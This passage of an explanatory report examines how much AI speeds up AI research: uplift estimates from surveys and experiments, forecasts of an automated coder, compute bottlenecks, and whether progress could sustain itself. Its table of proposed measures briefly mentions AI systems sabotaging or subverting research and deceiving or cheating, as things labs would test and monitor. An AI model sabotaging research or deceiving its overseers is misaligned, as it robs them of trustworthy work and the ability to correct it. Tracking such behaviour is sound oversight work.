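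Other estimates of the labour uplift needed to double progress differ. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses about 5 for overall progress. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), guesses 3.5. The formula above gives the same figure for doubling software progress alone, so Kwa may be estimating only that.

Anthropic has claimed that the uplift would need to be roughly ten times what it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so the requirement would be about 40. Greenblatt doubts this, and the formula supports him, since it implies that a labour uplift of 40 would make software progress more than seven times as fast. Anthropic could be right only if labour matters much less than Greenblatt assumes, or if the survey answers measure something other than labour uplift.

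### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. In October 2025 a post from Redwood Research argued that even a 90 percent share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that is worth very little. So the fact that engineers now write only a fifth of the code doesn't imply that they are five times as productive.

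The volume of code is also an unreliable measure of the speedup. According to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, a typical Anthropic engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much planning and review as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean that planning and review have sped up too, or that much of the new code gets less of them. Kwa's note for METR adds that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, and that researchers may be producing code that adds nothing to their research because they enjoy producing it.

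Anthropic's other main figure, which covers whole research tasks, is the share of its AI research that AI does with only high-level human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (complete autonomy). The 26 percent refers to work that AI leads. AI at least collaborates in over 90 percent of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

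This measure covers research much better than a count of code does, but Claude is rating the contribution of Claude models. The sample also comes from July, when staff may already have been choosing tasks that suit AI. The share of work automated is also different from the labour uplift. If the 26 percent had taken up 26 percent of researchers' time, and AI now did it without supervision, the labour uplift from this work alone would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35.

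In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This goal is much less demanding than the automated researcher OpenAI plans for March 2028, because people still choose the intern's tasks.

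By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher's daily use would cost a customer over $600. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes it also had much more compute than in 2025.

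Some of OpenAI's evidence is less favorable to the agents, and perhaps more informative. Over the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. But fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one support team stopped holding its office hours. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the agents speed up research, and expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

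### Estimates of uplift

Estimates of uplift range from almost nothing to a factor of 12. They cover different people, periods and kinds of work.

| Estimate | Method | Kind of uplift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, late-2025 tools | Experiment with open-source developers | Coding tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Private judgement | Research labour | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Internal survey | Self-reported productivity | 4 (geometric mean) |
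| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal reports, cited by Cotra | Self-reported uplift from internal models | About 12 |

Of these, only the experiment directly compares work with and without AI. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later round, tasks with AI took 18 percent less time for returning developers and 4 percent less for new recruits (METR 2026). These are uplifts of about 1.2 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96). Both uncertainty ranges include the possibility of no speed-up.

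These figures are probably too low. Some developers who find AI very useful didn't want to work without it, so they stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks where AI would help most. The participants also didn't work at AI companies, where staff have stronger internal models and can run far more agents.

The speed-ups reported in the staff surveys are probably too high. People are bad at judging their own speed-up, and they may think of the task that went best or count work they would never have done by hand. Employees of an AI company may also want its product to succeed. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's staff, who know this research, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the wider survey of technical workers.

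A geometric mean reduces the influence of a few very large answers. If one person reports an uplift of 1.3 and another reports 8, the ordinary average is 4.65 and the geometric mean is the square root of 1.3 × 8, or about 3.2. But if everyone is too optimistic, the geometric mean will still be too high.

Surveys can also understate uplift. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people get used to AI and expect more of it, and that they may leave out tasks that are no longer part of their job. These effects seem unlikely to outweigh respondents' optimism. Labour uplift in spring 2026 was probably closer to Greenblatt's 1.7 than to the survey's 4, but some of the difference between the spring and autumn figures is surely real growth.

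### How fast Anthropic's models improve

Another approach is to measure overall progress and work back to the uplift, which METR's assessment of Anthropic makes possible. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

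These differences greatly change the estimated uplift. If AI caused the whole acceleration, and software and training compute contributed equally before it, Greenblatt's formula gives a labour uplift of about 6.5 for an acceleration factor of 1.9 and about 3 for a factor of 1.4. Cotra points out that her figure of about 10 fits the 12 that staff report, but the data are also consistent with a much lower one.

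METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But Tadepalli argues that the compute Anthropic uses for research explains part of it. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more chips, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. On this calculation, AI's share falls below 50 percent. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how many chips Anthropic bought. METR also saw far more of the evidence than Tadepalli did, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

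Some of the dispute is about definitions. If the company bought the extra chips only because AI made them worth buying, AI indirectly caused the whole gain. But uplift in the strict sense compares the same work with and without AI, so it excludes any gain from the extra chips.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the gain was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. After t months,

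uplift = 1 + 2^(t / 5)

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in about spring 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

| Change | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift is 1.7 | 24 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
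| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 |

The doubling time affects the waiting time most, because the two are proportional. The present uplift matters about as much only if it is very close to 1, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the uplift.

The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because two colleagues thought growth was slower.

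Constant exaggeration would not affect this calculation. If staff always report three times the true gain, the true gain has still grown twelvefold. But if exaggeration has grown, perhaps because using agents became fashionable, the calculated doubling time is too short. The autumn reports of a twelvefold uplift suggest a doubling time of three to four months since April, though staff may not have been answering the same question each time.

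The forecast also assumes the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project expects growth to speed up somewhat as the automated coder gets close. One of its forecasters thinks uplift could level off, even as the models get better at writing code, if AI systems' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill. People would then have to keep checking the work.

### Measures that would give a clearer picture

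Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They recommend using several together, since each has weaknesses.

| Measure | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Which parts of AI research could AI do? |
| AI alone, people alone, and both together on the same tasks | Do people still improve the result? |
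| Tests in which an AI system has orders to sabotage research | Would the company's checks catch it? |
| Tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | How closely do people need to watch the AI? |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast is software improving? |
| Staff surveys | Where do researchers think AI helps, and how much? |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Does AI influence which large training runs go ahead? |
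| How researchers spend their time | Are people moving from doing research to directing and checking AI? |
| Defects in AI work, by level of human review | How many errors get past reviewers? |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How often does this happen, and how serious is it? |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Does the company need fewer people, or do some gain far more from AI? |
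| Division of compute between uses | Is more of it going to AI workers? |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Is the company replacing labour with computing? |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much authority has the company given it? |

Comparing AI alone, people alone and both together comes closest to measuring uplift. It would also estimate the three quantities in Cotra's stages of automation, though only for the chosen tasks. This comparison is expensive because skilled people have to do the same work under controlled conditions. Staff numbers are much easier to collect but harder to interpret, since people may become more valuable to a company just before it can do without them, which might lead it to hire more.

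The most useful figures for resolving the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration would be the company's spending on researchers, on compute for experiments and on compute for AI workers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this breakdown. With several years of such data, outsiders could check how much of the acceleration came from extra experiments and replace Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 with measured ones.

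## How much faster research would go once AI does all of it

If AI systems could do every research job at a company, most guesses are that its models would improve between 2 and 20 times as fast, even though the company would soon have the equivalent of millions of researchers. These guesses are for the immediate effect of full automation, before the AI researchers have built better versions of themselves.

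### Twenty million researchers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one day of a researcher's work:

10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

The 10 trillion is a rough figure for OpenAI alone. The 500,000 comes from RE-Bench, where models produced about that many tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Epoch AI, whose method they follow, estimated about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI can already do.

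Chan and colleagues assume that a system with expert-level research ability would need about as much computing as today's systems. It might need much more. Most solutions in RE-Bench scored close to zero, so the 500,000 tokens a system used in eight hours often didn't produce what an expert would in that time. If expert work took 100 times as much computing, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 200,000. The estimate also uses all the company's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers. If the company gave research 5 percent of that capacity, it would have one million researchers under the original assumption about computing. Even 200,000 is far more than the few thousand people who do the work now.

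The 20 million is a quantity of work, which a company could divide in different ways. It could run 20 million agents at human speed or, if its chips allowed, 400,000 agents at 50 times human speed. Fast agents are more useful when one task has to wait for another.

### Why the speed-up is smaller than the headcount

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding, 20 on planning and analysis, and 30 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes only the coding 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5 days, so it runs about twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

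Full automation would speed up the rest of the human work too. If AI also does the planning and analysis 100 times faster, the project takes 30.7 days, a little over three times as fast as before. Nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments. The speed-up from full automation therefore depends mainly on whether AI researchers can learn as much from fewer, smaller or shorter experiments.

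Kokotajlo and Lifland think that even a superhuman coder would help with this. They base their forecast of a fivefold speed-up on how abundant coding would change a company's use of its chips. Today, a company divides its chips among several teams, partly because each team leaves chips idle while it writes code. A team given all of the chips instead of 20 percent might work only 1.5 times as fast. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might work 5 times as fast. The company could then concentrate its chips on whichever project mattered most.

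| Change brought by a superhuman coder | Guessed effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Using smaller experiments and favouring research that needs less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Finding bugs before a run, watching it and stopping it early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
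| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Together these guesses give a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. They were cautious partly because a longer list of the same kind gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they found too high to believe. Multiplying the effects probably counts some savings twice. If a team replaces a large experiment with a small one, for example, stopping it early saves much less.

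### Three companies with the same compute

Another way to estimate the effect of much more labour is to ask what would happen with much less. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. Each has total compute equivalent to 10 million H100s (a widely used AI chip) running for a year, but they have very different amounts of labour.

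| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody better than the median researcher at a frontier company | The usual mix | All among the best in the world |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much work as 10 million people, which is within Chan and colleagues' range.

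SlowCorp would probably do badly, because its staff would have only a week to plan experiments, write the code and learn from the results, and would waste most of their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. They argue that if moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes research at least 10 times as productive, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should do at least as much. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects much less has to explain either why SlowCorp would do fairly well or why extra labour stops being useful at about the level companies have today.

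Diminishing returns might explain it. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows very little wheat, but a hundred times the usual water does not help much without more land. A simple formula for research with the same property is

progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, progress is 1. Cutting labour to a tenth reduces progress to 0.18, making research 5.5 times slower, while raising labour tenfold increases progress only to 1.8. SlowCorp's research could therefore be very slow without AutomatedCorp's being very fast. A company that balances its spending between people and chips may well be near the point where losing labour slows research much more than adding labour speeds it up.

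Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some of this. They cut SlowCorp's staff by a factor of 5 but raise AutomatedCorp's by a factor of 50, treating each change as worth roughly a factor of 3. They doubt that the balance between people and chips explains much more, because the compute used in AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so their spending doesn't show what such speed would be worth.

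They also imagine aliens with the same chips as ours but much slower and less able researchers. A research staff like ours would be an enormous improvement for them. The aliens would be wrong to assume that extra labour stops being useful at their current level, and we might be making the same mistake about ours. This is a good reason not to assume that returns fall sharply at today's level of labour. But it doesn't show that returns stay high through such a large increase, so the factor of 20 still rests on intuition.

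The comparison also exaggerates SlowCorp's difficulties in some ways. People need time to get started on a project, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. And if a few exceptional researchers produce most of the important ideas, losing them could slow research more than raising everyone else to their level would speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland accept both points but don't think they change the conclusion much.

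### Whether experiments would hold research back

Researchers who have worked at AI companies also expect compute to limit the benefits of extra labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five of them. They imagined their company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

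The five thought overall AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much it could help to choose experiments better. One argued that many people are already excellent at this and that noisy results limit anyone's skill. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI might gain a lot by finding more of them.

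They also mentioned ways to use less compute. Teams could run many more small experiments, since these mainly take time to code. But small experiments can mislead. Training with human feedback works on GPT-3, for example, but might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. AI researchers could also work on things that need little compute, such as specialised versions of existing models or the software that lets a model use tools. One interviewee suggested having most of the AI workforce write high-quality training data for the next model.

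The sample was very small, with only five people from Forethought's professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers also depended on how the interviewers asked. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the direct guesses have a geometric mean of about 5. When the same people separately estimated the gains from debugging, better priorities and so on, their estimates multiplied to about 14.

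Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in what companies had bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024, and estimated a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It describes how strongly companies shift from people to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages:

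compute per worker ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips sets a maximum speed for research at any given stage, however many researchers the company has.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, which means a company would use six times as much compute per worker if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments comparable in size to the company's largest training runs, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing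 unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The difference comes from whether one uses the price of compute or the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if they could easily use it in place of people. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

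The data are too poor to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess many of the wages. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, extrapolating from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive and cites a very different estimate, in which about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor everywhere would not affect σ, but one that changed over the decade could overturn either result.

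Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) challenges the idea that near-frontier experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers during those years, which could have hidden the bottleneck's effect.

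The same research note shows how much the strength of the bottleneck matters, using a standard formula from economics:

speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute stays fixed at 1, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and research speed has a ceiling. If a company with 4,000 researchers gets Chan and colleagues' 20 million, its labour grows 5,000-fold.

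| ρ | Speed-up with 5,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 14 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 29 | About 1,000 |
| 0 | 71 | None |

The strength of the bottleneck matters much more here than the exact size of the workforce. With ρ at −0.2, assuming a workforce of 2 million instead of 20 million would reduce the speed-up only from 14 to 9.

Estimates of ρ in the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and a well-known one for American manufacturing is about −0.4. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, not thousands, and the studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also replace a large experiment with a small one, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine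 factory. These are good reasons to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies to AI research, but they don't establish the right figure. Values from −0.4 to −0.15 would give speed-ups of about 5 to 20 times, which fits the upper part of the interviewees' range.

### Work that has to happen in order

More chips would not remove every delay. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one would. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models ignore the extreme version of this problem, because they assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's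 productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell proposes that a company's useful research labour is the smaller of the labour it has and the labour it can organise. How much it can organise depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which includes any tool for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can keep only 500,000 of them usefully busy, the other 19.5 million add nothing.

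AI researchers may be much easier to organise than people. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the limit considerably, perhaps all at once. Raising it further would be a separate research problem.

Some experiments also have to be run in order. Suppose a team needs to run ten three-day experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. If people take four days between experiments to interpret the result and prepare the next run, the project takes 30 days of running and 36 days of thinking. AI researchers who think 50 times as fast would cut the 36 days to less than one, making the whole project about twice as fast. More AI researchers working at human speed might not help at all. More chips would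 let the team run other projects at the same time, but the team would need faster chips, shorter experiments or a plan with fewer steps to finish this one sooner.

Researchers have hardly studied how strongly these limits apply to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before they start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Companies that already run thousands of agents could do this fairly easily.

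### Tasks that stay slow

The same reasoning applies to any task that AI can't speed up. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a collection of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest. How much they do so depends on a parameter that works like ρ. Jones often sets it to −1, which is about the median in a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study compared teams of people, so it may not be a good guide to research by machines.

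If machines accounted for a third of research spending and became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would become only 2.25 times as fast with the parameter at −1. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because a third of the work would no longer slow it down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory could spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks.

AI makes much more difference when it takes over tasks from people. If infinitely capable machines took over 25 percent of the tasks people now do, research could be up to 4 times as fast. At 50 percent the limit would be 9 times, and at 90 percent, 225 times. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones gives an example from economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a person a lifetime, but understanding of the economy has not advanced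 nearly as fast.

Under full automation, human tasks would no longer slow research down, but experiments still would. Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much smaller gains in fields where experiments are a large part of the work, such as particle physics. AI research shares features with both, since its product is software but testing an idea can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

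Jones's formula gives a rough figure for this mixed case. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If AI made this labour free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, progress would be 2.25 times as fast with the parameter at −1, and about 11 times as fast at −0.2. Both figures assume the company can spend the saved salaries on more experiments. If it can't get more chips, progress would be 1.5 times as fast at −1 and about 8 times as fast at −0.2.

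## Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

An AI workforce that made research ten times as fast would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. It would also make AI software more efficient, so more AI researchers could run on the same chips. Progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers double the software's efficiency, so that after two months the company can run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the acceleration does not sustain itself.

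Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write the next four and a half in just over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce doubles each time while the work required grows by only 50%, so progress accelerates.

### The condition for acceleration

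Economists have a standard equation that contains both effects. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI, with A for the quality of the software and E for effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed:

rate at which A rises = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress they make in a month. If λ is 0.5, it raises progress by only about 40 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

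β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a team of fixed size, a β of 0 would give the same percentage improvement every month. With a β of 1, the monthly percentage halves each time the software gets twice as good.

The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, which is A^(−β) × E^λ.
2. Under full automation, AI systems supply all the labour, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much of it from the same chips. E is therefore proportional to A.
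3. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).
4. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

The ratio λ / β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Step 2 is nearly true by definition when research makes models cheaper to run, but more efficient training gives the company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

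Ord also uses r, but for the exponent of A in the rate of improvement, which is 1 + λ − β once AI supplies the labour. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. The published estimates for AI research are of the ratio.

Progress could be very fast even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that when full automation arrives, software quality doubles in one month. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in just under a year. Progress slows substantially only after that. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

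### Estimates of r

When software quality and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. If software efficiency tripled each year while research effort doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. They used published papers as a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give 90 percent intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

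Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of spending, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. However, this method leaves out the outside research that OpenAI built on.

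To show how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at the present pace, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Nine doublings take

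4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate speed-up from full automation. If automation made research five times as fast straight away, the same nine doublings would take about three and a half months.

The value of λ is a more serious problem. In the standard model, as Ord presents it, λ can't exceed 1, because extra researchers partly repeat one another's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplied their progress by 2.6. That is barely possible, since researchers also help one another, but the 1.40 figure probably reflects poor data.

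The ratio of λ to β alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on their sizes. Chan and colleagues do not vary λ, so the last two rows of this table show the results of repeating their calculation with the same r and smaller values of λ.

| λ | β | r (λ / β) | Ord's exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Months |
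|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 9 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% | 12 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 91% | 24 | 44 |

If λ is 0.5, the software would have to become about 17 million times as good before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 500 times as good in the original calculation. It might reach the limit of possible improvement first. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

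### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The biggest doubt concerns compute. If growth in chips explains some of what looks like software progress, r would be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r would fall to a third of its estimated value under the simple assumption that labour accounts for only a third of research effort and only labour grows. All their estimates would then drop below 1, with the highest falling from 1.9 to about 0.6. The right correction could be smaller or larger, because nobody knows how strictly experiment compute limits research.

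Some software improvements also need more compute to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips. The limit is less extreme for real software, though Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that progress has favoured large training runs. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, a company would have good reason to look for methods that use small runs better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

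The measures of labour are also poor, and the errors could be in either direction. A count of papers on language models leaves out people in other fields whose work turned out to be useful. For example, transformers commonly use shortcuts between their layers, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. But adding every computer-vision paper would count much work unrelated to language. These omissions distort r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research in the count. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at companies. If they are right, including academic research would raise the estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI, perhaps above 1.

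They also had to assume a constant rate of software progress because they had only an average. If progress sped up when companies began training models to reason at length, the average would not show it.

Another problem is that the estimates use training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute the models need to run. Research may bring quite different returns in the two areas. Cunningham and colleagues show that gains in one area can also lead to gains in the other. If models need less compute to run, a company can put more agents to work on training, and better-trained models can find ways to reduce that compute further. This extra loop could push progress past the threshold even if gains in training alone would not.

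At present the extra loop seems weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and the returns to spending on it fell much more slowly.

The estimates of r may also be too low. Chan and colleagues note that most of them leave out post-training and the software that lets models use tools. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, a more capable model adds more to research than the equation allows for. Similarly, Ord points out that models of AI progress that count only efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays the same. This is something of a lower bound, because AI could also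 work on making its successors more intelligent.

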